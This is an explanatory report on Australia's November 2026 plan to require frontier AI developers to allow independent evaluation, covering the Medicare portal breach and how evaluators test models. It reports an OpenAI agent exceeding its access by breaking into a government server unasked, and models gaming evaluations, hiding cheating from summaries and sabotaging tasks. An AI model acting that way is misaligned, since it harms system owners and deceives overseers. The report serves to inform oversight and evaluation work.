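# Independent evaluation of frontier AI models under Australia's November 2026 reforms

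## What Australia announced on 10 November 2026

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate six duties for companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and that a new regulator would enforce them. One duty is to let outsiders evaluate the models. Outside testers have so far worked mostly by agreement with the companies, which were free to refuse. A legal duty would be a considerable change, though how large depends on details the government has not yet settled.

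### Models, developers and evaluators

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Many frontier models can also work as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Not even a model's developers can predict everything it will be able to do, which is much of the reason for testing it.

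Australia has not yet defined "frontier" AI in law, and a model that led the field two years ago may be ordinary now. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the government defines frontier AI companies as developers of "the most technologically advanced models". A court would find that definition hard to apply. The European Union's AI Act, by comparison, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

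The developer is the company that trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model is not the model's developer, so the duties as announced would not fall on the bank.

In an independent evaluation, people the developer does not control test a model or check the developer's safety claims. They might set the model hacking exercises, try to persuade it to help with a biological weapon, or go through the company's records to see whether the protections it describes are in place. Developers run similar tests themselves, often extensively. But a company that has spent a great deal on a model and wants to sell it has reasons to interpret its own results favourably, and outsiders cannot easily find out which tests it left out. Independence is also a matter of degree, since a consultancy that the developer chose and pays is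 more independent than the developer's own staff but less independent than a government laboratory. The government has not said how independent it intends evaluators to be.

### The six duties

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in Canberra, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), that the legislation would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The government's release, *New Australian AI Safety and Security Protections*, contains the six duties. In substance, a developer would have to:

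1. keep security controls over its models throughout development and deployment;
2. take responsibility for managing serious risks from them;
3. "allow independent evaluation of their models";
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. publish its safety and security frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out what dangers it looks for and what it will do on finding them;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

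The evaluation duty would probably rely partly on the other duties. A published framework would give evaluators some company claims to check. A bad result might matter mainly through the second duty, since a developer that had learned of a serious risk from an evaluator and done nothing would have trouble showing that it was managing the risk. The sixth duty could let the government put the details of evaluation in standards that it can revise, leaving only the outline in an Act of Parliament. That would suit a technology that changes every few months, but it would give Parliament less say over the details, which matter most. All of this is inference from a short list, as the government has not explained how the duties are to work together.

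On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review and accepted all of them. It had commissioned the review after learning that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal without authority. The recommendations and the duties both deal with incident reporting, but EconoTimes treated them as separate, and they differ in force. The review asked the government to *consider* mandatory reporting within set times, and to examine changes to criminal law, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence. Accepting these recommendations does not yet commit the government to making the changes. The fourth duty is a firmer commitment because the government has said it intends to legislate for incident reporting.

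### What it means to "allow" an evaluation

The verb "allow" implies that frontier developers would have to give others access to carry out evaluations, but would not have to commission an evaluation or meet a set standard. This is roughly the position of a restaurant, which has to let a food inspector into the kitchen. By contrast, a listed company has to hire an auditor, and a carmaker has to show that a new car meets safety standards before selling it.

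Testing under this duty depends on someone other than the developer acting first. If no evaluator asks for access, or none has the staff to use it, a developer could comply for years without anyone testing any of its models. A developer that gave evaluators access would not breach the duty even if its model performed alarmingly. A clean result would not give the developer a licence either, because the government has announced no approval that depends on test results.

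This is weaker than a compulsory audit because the testing might never happen, but it may be stronger if the regulator chooses the evaluator. A company that commissions its own test picks and pays the tester and negotiates the terms, which gives a tester who hopes for repeat business a reason to please the company. It is unclear whether Australia intends the regulator to choose, since a developer that let in a contractor of its own choosing could also say it was allowing an independent evaluation.

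The required depth of access is also unclear. A developer could claim to have complied by giving evaluators an ordinary customer account, or by lending them a version of the model without its refusal training (the training that teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests) and letting them question its engineers. Evaluators would learn far more from the second arrangement. The timing of evaluation is unclear too. Xinhua reported that Albanese spoke of security controls "across all stages of development and deployment", but its account of the evaluation duty has no such phrase. That omission is weak evidence that the government intends evaluation at only some stages, because the account is a short summary.

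Several news reports have made the duty sound firmer than it is. *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* (White) lists "third-party model evaluation" among the specific requirements. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the legislation would "mandate independent model evaluations". An AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) says the rules require "independent checks". Any of these could lead a reader to think that every frontier model sold in Australia will undergo an outside test. The government has promised less than that. Xinhua's "allow" and EconoTimes' "permit" paraphrase its promise more accurately.

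The bill's drafters may choose a stronger verb than the one in the press release, or attach conditions to it, so the press release is not a firm guide to what the law will require. The drafters can draw on stronger advice from the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament set up in August. In October the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported.

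### Three public bodies

The government proposes to create the regulator through the same legislation. It calls the regulator "targeted", which suggests it would deal with frontier companies and leave the rest of the economy's use of AI to others. The regulator would enforce the duties, and companies that failed to comply would face what the government calls significant penalties, though their size is not publicly known. Mills expected civil penalties, which an Australian regulator generally has to ask a court to impose.

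The Australian AI Safety Institute (the Australian Institute) is a government technical body with no power to punish anyone. Ayres and Charlton, then the minister and assistant minister responsible for technology, announced it in November 2025 in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. They said it would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the Institute monitors, tests and advises, while existing agencies and regulators remain responsible for harms in their own fields. For example, the privacy regulator would still handle a privacy breach involving AI, with technical help from the Institute.

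The Institute has its own specialists, and in *AI safety science* the department names two partners for it: the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Charlton said in a speech that the Institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI", testing the most powerful models. He is a minister praising a body his own government set up, and the phrase could cover anything from privileged access to an unreleased model to something much more routine. His account does make clear that the Institute was testing models before developers had any duty to allow it. The access presumably depends on the developers' consent, which they could withdraw.

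Under the November plan, the new regulator would work with the Institute and draw on its technical expertise. The government has not committed to having the Institute test the models and the regulator deal with any company that refuses, though that would be an obvious arrangement. "Independent evaluation" could equally mean testing by private firms, universities or another country's safety institute.

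Albanese announced the immediate establishment of the Office of AI in July 2026, within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and promised a single national framework for the technology, according to the Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction*. A briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), describes the Office as responsible for coordinating the design of the new AI standards and bringing together AI-related work across government. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* says the Office will draft the standards. "Coordinating" is probably more accurate for legislation, because specialist parliamentary counsel normally write Australian government bills. The Office matters here because it is close to the Prime Minister and will have a large part in deciding what "independent evaluation"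 means, although the job Albanese announced for it does not include testing models.

### Where the law stands

The six duties Albanese announced on 10 November are proposals. No developer will have to admit an evaluator under them until both houses of Parliament have passed a bill and the resulting Act has come into force.

The November announcement added the frontier duties to the AI Standards, a much broader legislative programme that was already under way. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised "a set of Australian Standards for AI" in *AI in Australia's interests* in July, two months before the government told the public about the Medicare portal. The July headlines were about other matters, with Information Age leading on energy rules for data centres and payment for Australian creatives whose work AI companies use. If the duties end up in one bill with the provisions on copyright and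 data centres, a dispute over either of those provisions could also delay model evaluation.

Reports conflict on the timetable. In July Information Age reported that the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027. On 21 November Mills gave the same date for the regulator and the frontier duties. But EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date, and that more detail would follow further work and consultation. The most likely explanation is that the government still expects to introduce legislation for the AI Standards as a whole in early 2027, but ministers chose not to commit to that date for the new duties. Mills is also less reliable than EconoTimes here, because the article's headline describes Australia as "legislating" the obligations, which it had not done. Early 2027 is best read as the government's target for introducing a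 bill, with debate, amendment and any grace period for companies to follow.

Separate privacy rules, under an Act that Parliament passed in 2024, have a firm start date of 10 December 2026, but they do not include the six duties.

Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the joint committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, including an AI safety regulator of the kind the Prime Minister had already announced and a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The recommendations have no legal force either. The government has to decide which to adopt, and it can do so while the bill is still being prepared.

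### What the government has still to decide

On evaluation alone, the bill or the standards made under it will have to answer at least these questions:

- Who counts as an independent evaluator, and does the regulator or the developer choose?
- When must a developer give access: during training, before release, after release, or whenever the regulator asks? Does the duty cover a model that the company uses only internally?
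- How deep does the access go? An evaluator might get what any customer gets, or a model with its safeguards removed, or the company's internal documents and staff.
- Which models are covered, and what does "operating in Australia" mean for a foreign company that has no office there but puts a model online for anyone to download?
- Who sees the results? Publishing them in full would inform the public and might also inform attackers.
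- What happens after a bad result? The regulator might be able to delay a release, demand changes, or do nothing beyond taking note.
- Who pays for the evaluators' time and computing? The government has published no estimate of what compliance would cost.

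## From the Medicare portal breach to the evaluation duty

A year before the November announcement, the Australian government was backing away from binding rules on AI. During 2025 it dropped a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on developing and using AI, the Canberra news site Region (2026) reported. It also scrapped an expert advisory body a few months after announcing it, having spent almost $200,000 searching for members.

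The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and voluntary guidance. Its safety chapter, by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, warned that AI was likely to worsen existing national security risks and create "new and unknown threats". For AI incidents, it pointed to the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, which sets out how the government handles emergencies of all kinds. Such arrangements help mainly after something has gone wrong, and they give nobody a right to examine a model beforehand.

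Little had changed by 1 April 2026, when the government responded to the November 2024 final report of a Senate inquiry into AI. In its response, the Australian Government (2026) likened AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies. The comparison fits a policy of regulating uses of AI sector by sector and leaving model developers mostly alone, although governments regulate power stations as well as the uses of electricity.

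OpenAI did not tell the government about the June Medicare breach until September, so the breach cannot explain why the government promised AI Standards in July. Parliament did not know about the breach either when it set up the joint committee. Both Houses voted for it on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook*, a law firm's briefing by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026). In *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, opposition frontbenchers Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) claimed the committee as an opposition initiative that the government had backed.

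In November, news coverage such as *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) presented the new measures as a response to the breach. That description fits the duties for frontier developers, but the plan to legislate on AI predated the breach.

### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The most detailed account of what followed is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The government tabled these documents in Parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

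The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The government agency Services Australia runs this web portal, which publishes figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent broke into the portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Albanese dated the incident to 18 June, probably because it was still 18 June in California.

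OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public page for requesting statistics, without an account or password. The agent used this to read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and to list files. It also created a small test file on the server and read it back. Albanese said it had obtained public and non-public files after finding a way around access blocks, and Services Australia confirmed that it had written files to an internal server.

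OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or set up a way to return. Albanese said in November that the government did not believe the agent had obtained personal information and that an investigation was continuing. He called the incident "minor" for personal privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that draws on Guardian and Reuters reports. The post also cites the Guardian's finding that the agent accessed three other systems in June.

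The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used internally for training and evaluation, and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) described the model somewhat differently, as having "bypassed safeguards" during training, which would mean the safeguards in place were too weak. On OpenAI's account, some of the usual safeguards were missing, so testing the safeguards on its public products would have shown little about this model.

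Nobody had told the agent to break into anything, and OpenAI said it had not authorised what the model did. The case therefore differed from ordinary hacking, in which a person picks a target. It also differed from most of what earlier Australian policy had covered, because no business or customer outside OpenAI was using the model. The national privacy and consumer regulators would normally come across an AI system through the people who use it or whom it harms.

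### Three months before the government knew

OpenAI missed the break-in when it happened. Its security team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. The company took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia.

At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using the agency's public address for reporting weaknesses in its systems. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Cyber-security staff found it the following afternoon, during a daily review of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday 14 September. On Tuesday they confirmed the weakness, and the agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate.

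The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email and 92 days after the break-in. Services Australia could have been quicker, but OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, since 83 of those days passed before it sent the email. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI published an apology on 29 September and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

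The Australian Institute learned that a frontier model had broken into an Australian government system well after the news had reached a public tip-off inbox. This was awkward for the government because Charlton had praised the Institute's access to the most powerful models. That voluntary access evidently did not lead developers to volunteer information about incidents.

The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The company held nearly all the information. It had the records of what the agent did, decided when to search them, and wrote the first description of the damage. Services Australia could check the weakness in its own server, but not how the model had behaved elsewhere or how often OpenAI's other agents did similar things.

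On its own, the breach supports compulsory incident reporting much more directly than compulsory access for evaluators. Under a rule requiring notice within, say, three days of discovery, the Australian government would have been told in mid-August. The argument for outside evaluation is that OpenAI did not notice the breach for weeks, and a reporting rule would not have required notice until it did. Whether earlier testing would have caught the problem is harder to say, and depends on when evaluators get access.

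### What the rapid review asked for

Albanese's first public response focused on international action. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he was stressing the need for global safeguards in late September. At home, the government ordered departments to urgently check the security of their outdated computer systems and commissioned a rapid review.

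The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, working with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate, the Australian Institute and Services Australia. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, gave it five subjects:

- reporting requirements for AI-driven cyber incidents and related safety incidents
- roles and information-sharing within government
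- what AI firms should have to tell the government, and how they should cooperate, during an incident
- whether existing laws and penalties were enough to deter such incidents
- the defences of the government's own networks.

The review's terms did not list evaluating models before an incident. They did say that the review should inform the development of the AI Standards, so the reviewers could have raised such evaluation.

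Only one of the 18 recommendations mentions evaluation. According to EconoTimes, it is that the Australian Institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and AI evaluation. This concerns the Institute's staff and equipment and places no obligation on developers. Accepting all 18 recommendations therefore did not commit the government to the third duty, which requires developers to let evaluators in. Ministers made the separate and considerably bolder decision to impose that duty.

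The recommendation may still matter a good deal, because the third duty needs evaluators with enough staff and computers. If the Institute concludes that it needs far more of both, the government will have to pay for them or rely on other evaluators. EconoTimes did not report any figure from the review.

Two other recommendations could affect evaluators, though neither mentions them. Under Recommendation 4, the government would look at ways to encourage timely reports of AI incidents and near misses, such as by protecting disclosures by "AI developers and others". The recommendation compares these protections with Australia's existing "limited use" protections, which restrict what the government can do with information a company gives it about a cyber incident. An outside evaluator who had signed a confidentiality agreement and then found something alarming might need that kind of protection.

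The possible "failure to prevent" offence comes from Recommendation 8. It would apply where a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". If Parliament created such an offence, a company that had received a written warning from an evaluator would find that argument much harder to make. A company might also cite a clean report as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps. Both consequences are inferences from the recommendation, which asks only for options.

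The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers rejected a compulsory evaluation duty or never discussed it. The review was also limited as an inquiry into what went wrong, because Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered, took part in it.

### OpenAI before the committee

The joint committee held its hearings in public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared early, at the start of October, as did Anthropic, according to White in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Kwon apologised for the June incident. According to Xinhua, he said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet in a way it is not supposed to, and that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

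Supporting a reporting rule was a fairly small concession by then, since the Prime Minister was already complaining in public about the delay. The claim about new monitoring matters more for the evaluation duty, because the committee had only Kwon's word for it and outsiders cannot check it from a customer account. To find out whether the monitoring works, an evaluator would have to see it running inside OpenAI, and preferably try to get a model past it.

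In an opinion piece on 7 October, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called it "disappointing" that committee members had not asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh gave evidence two weeks later, Senator Jonno Duniam, one of the committee's leaders, demanded to know why he had not supplied those questions beforehand (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). In the title of another critical article, *AI Select Committee*, The Point asked whether the inquiry was "an exercise in scrutiny, or a corporate sales pitch".

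Duniam had a point about process, but the exchange also shows the limits of a hearing. Politicians who do not know how a company trains its models need someone else to tell them what to ask, and cannot easily judge the answers. This is a reason to give technical people their own access.

### The October letter

The committee seems to have come to a similar view. On the night of 12 October, well before its final report, it wrote to Albanese with advice. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, and that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. The committee argued, in Xinhua's account, that the June breach and its late disclosure had shown the need for robust safeguards on Australian data, and it asked for an immediate review of the protections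 on government data repositories. It also wanted a continuing parliamentary inquiry and a review of copyright settings.

Senator Pocock soon complained that the Prime Minister's office had vetted the letter. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) treated the vetting as fact in its headline but as an accusation in its photo caption. Vetting would not necessarily have meant rewriting, but if the complaint is right, the letter is a less reliable guide to what the committee wanted, since members may have settled for what they thought the government would accept. Some contact with the government would have been unsurprising, because the committee was bipartisan and included government members, but an inquiry is still less independent than it looks if the main recipient of its advice reads it in draft.

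Four weeks later the government announced the six duties. They keep the idea of outside scrutiny but leave out most of the letter's detail.

| The committee's letter, October | The government's announcement, November | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Put independent experts inside leading AI companies | Developers must "allow independent evaluation of their models" | Outsiders still get in, but no one has to be there permanently |
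| Have those experts report safety findings and incidents | Developers must notify the government of incidents and publish their safety frameworks | The company does the reporting itself |
| Give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of training in Australia | No mention of security agencies, early access or conditions on training | Dropped, or left for the bill |
| Set up a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI | Not among the duties | Parliament would have to act separately |

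The first change matters most because an expert working inside a company could notice things that nobody had thought to test for, such as a batch of training runs in which agents had got into other people's computers. An evaluator under the third duty would examine a model, perhaps for a few weeks, and then leave. Placing experts inside companies also has drawbacks, and the government may have had good reasons for choosing a lighter requirement, but it has not published them.

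The change in who reports is also a loss from the committee's point of view, because the letter would have given the government a second source of information. Under the duties as announced, the company that has suffered or caused an incident would still write the first account of it, but it would face a deadline and a threat of penalties, which OpenAI did not face in September.

The government went further than the letter in two respects. It proposed a regulator with penalties, which does not appear in Xinhua's account of the committee's advice. It also aimed the duties at all frontier companies operating in Australia, while the committee had linked early access to whether a company trained its models there. That condition would have left a large gap, because a company could avoid it by training elsewhere, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI was training its experimental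 model in Australia.

Demanding early access is in some tension with the rapid review, which calls on the government to encourage frontier companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia. The demand would make Australia less attractive, at least to companies with a choice of countries. But the period when companies are deciding whether to come might also be the only time Australia has much bargaining power, since a company that wants land, electricity and planning approval for a large data centre has reason to agree to terms.

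When a reporter asked Albanese on 10 November whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly, according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny. The incident would fairly clearly have breached the duty of rapid notification, since waiting four weeks to send an email is hard to describe as rapid. Whether it would have breached the evaluation duty is much less clear, because OpenAI could have let outsiders test every model it sold and still have run this one without showing it to anybody. The evaluation duty would apply to such a model only if the bill covers models that a company uses internally.

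Walsh doubted that penalties would change much. He said the companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wanted the people in charge to be criminally liable. His criticism also applies to evaluation, because a company could decide to refuse to admit evaluators and pay the fine if that cost less than delaying a release.

### The final report

The joint committee finished in late November, two weeks after the government announced its own plan. News coverage of its report focused on matters other than evaluation. Dynamic Business reported that the committee wanted payment for Australian creators whose work is used to train AI models, penalties for companies that do not comply, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools. Recommendation 44 concerned productivity in small and medium-sized businesses.

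The part closest to evaluation concerns companies that train advanced models in Australia. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee supported building capacity to train frontier models in the country. It wanted investment in data centres, some computing power reserved for domestic use, and conditions on the companies that do the training. This combines the review's aim of attracting the companies with the letter's aim of placing demands on them. Telecompaper's summary does not specify the conditions. Early access for security agencies would be the natural condition to carry over from October. If the committee did so, it has now asked twice for something that is missing from the government's six duties.

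Technology executives who spoke to Dynamic Business for *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the recommendations a solid start, provided action followed. Charlie Farah of the data company Qlik welcomed the committee's attention to data governance. Businesses like these mostly buy or build on other companies' models, so the frontier duties would not fall on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have more at stake in how the bill defines an independent evaluation. The committee's reports leave the government considerable freedom to negotiate that definition with them.

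## How outsiders evaluate a frontier model

The bill will have to define "evaluation" as well as "evaluator", because "evaluation" can mean anything from a few days of remote testing to interviews in the developer's offices. The most familiar kind is a test of a model's dangerous abilities, and most evaluators follow roughly the same steps.

### One evaluation from start to finish

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the work in enough detail for a reader to follow it from beginning to end.

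An evaluator first chooses a threat, since nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything. AISI chose cyber-attacks, which it has tracked since 2023. Hacking is well suited to testing because it could do serious harm and a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

The evaluator then needs a threat model, a specific account of who might do harm, how, and what help they would need. The question "Could this model help hackers?" is too vague to test. AISI's hardest exercises match a narrower scenario, in which an attacker who already has access to a poorly defended company's network tells the model to take over the rest and leaves it to work alone. A model could fail at this and still be dangerous in other ways, such as by writing convincing scam emails.

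Evaluation tasks have to resemble the threat they are meant to measure. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden information, the "flag". Each challenge tests a particular skill, and AISI grades them from beginner to expert. Real attacks combine dozens of skills, so AISI also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial exploration to full control. Another, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

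The evaluator and the developer also have to agree on access. AISI did not publish how long it had Mythos Preview or which of Anthropic's safeguards were on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which concerns a later test, says the institute's standard practice in cyber testing was to allow internet access and switch off the developers' misuse filters. A filter that blocked hacking requests would have hidden what the model could do.

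The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. A model that fails with a poor prompt and a few minutes of computing might succeed with good tools and far more time. AISI capped each attempt by the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The cap was 50 million tokens for the harder capture-the-flag challenges and 100 million for the cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap on the ranges, so AISI expected that a higher cap would have produced better results, and the scores are best read as a minimum.

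Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, averaged over five runs. In ten attempts at The Last Ones, it finished all 32 steps three times and averaged 22 steps. It did not complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems there, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, which is a useful but rough guide to what a score of 22 steps means. Comparing Mythos Preview with other models is more reliable because they attempted the same range. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, and no model before Mythos Preview had reached the end. No model had completed any expert-level challenge before April 2025.

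Finally, the evaluator reports what the results mean. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could by itself attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI drew no stronger conclusion because its test networks had no active defenders, lacked common security tools, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

AISI soon received a newer version of the same model. Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Anyone relying on the April figures in late May would have underestimated the model, even though AISI had done nothing wrong.

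### When the model cheats

Scoring was fairly simple for AISI because a model either retrieves a flag or does not. In June, the independent research group METR (2026) had much more trouble scoring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon". A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

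GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with such attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours.
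- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It based its most important finding, that the model could not fully automate AI research, on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

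Cheating extends well beyond one model. In July AISI reported it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read through what a model did as well as collect its scores. This takes time, and they often use other AI models to search the records.

METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report, and that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Even so, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. A legal duty could remove the developer's power to block findings, but only if the bill covers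 publication as well as access.

### Four kinds of test

AISI's test of Mythos Preview and METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol both measured capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Hacking and biology are the two main areas where evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, and biology is harder to test. Evaluators can't let a model help make a real pathogen, so they test parts of the process. In October 2026, for example, AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects the public less than it seems to.

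In a safeguards test, the evaluator leaves the model's protections on and tries to beat them, to find out whether a malicious customer could get at the model's dangerous abilities. A model may have several layers of protection. OpenAI says it trains the GPT-5.6 models to be safe, uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through, scans certain conversations as they happen, and looks for unsafe patterns across many conversations. An attack that gets past the model's training might still fail against the scanning. In February AISI published an automated method for producing "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's protections on a wide range of requests, and aimed it at the best-defended systems.

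Results on capability and safeguards are best interpreted together, because weak filters matter much more on a model that can take over a company's network than on one that cannot do anything dangerous.

Evaluators also test a model's tendency to misbehave, because neither sort of result shows whether it will break into something unasked, as the agent in the Medicare breach did. They give the model an ordinary job with an opportunity to do something wrong, and see what it does. AISI has tested whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research in a simulation where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software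 that other people will install. These tests are harder to interpret than tests of capability, partly because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

An evaluator can also do useful work without running the model, by checking whether the developer's evidence supports its written argument that the model is safe enough. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. METR thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, but doubted that the company's tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough.

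In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report, judging that it did not adequately support the conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR explained in an updated version of its review that it had used a draft of an internal Anthropic review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, so a reader with only the public copy could not have checked it properly. Reviews like this need much less computing power than tests do, which might suit a small national institute, but they depend on the developer handing over documents.

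### Levels of access

When a model gives a useless answer to a question about a dangerous virus, an evaluator with an ordinary customer account cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or refused to provide it. An evaluator with access to a version trained not to refuse can rule out a refusal, but that version might still be withholding information. If the evaluator can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, that may show whether it withheld information.

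| Access | What the evaluator gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that customers use, with its safeguards and usage limits | How the product behaves, and whether an ordinary user could get past its safeguards |
| Version without refusals or filters | A model that attempts dangerous requests | What the model could do for someone who had beaten the safeguards |
| Visible reasoning | The working that the model writes before it answers or acts | Signs of cheating, holding back or suspecting a test that the final answer leaves out |
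| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own examples | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities or strips away safeguards |
| Weights | The numbers that make up the model, and its internal activity as it runs | Whether that activity fits what the model writes, and weaknesses that questioning alone would miss |
| Internal documents and staff | Training details, full test results, incident records and interviews | What the developer tested and left out, how it uses the model itself, and whether its monitoring works |

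*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only question the model and read what it writes; access still counts as black-box if the developer has removed the model's refusals. "Grey-box" access gives a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access opens up the model's internal workings and allows fine-tuning. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box in this sense, but generous, because METR could question both the final model and a "railfree" version and read their raw reasoning.

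An evaluator who sees only a model's summaries can form a much more favourable impression of it than one who also reads its reasoning. The news site Forkast reports that when AISI examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often left cheating out of its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its reasoning. In 76% of the cases in which it actively continued an act of sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it.

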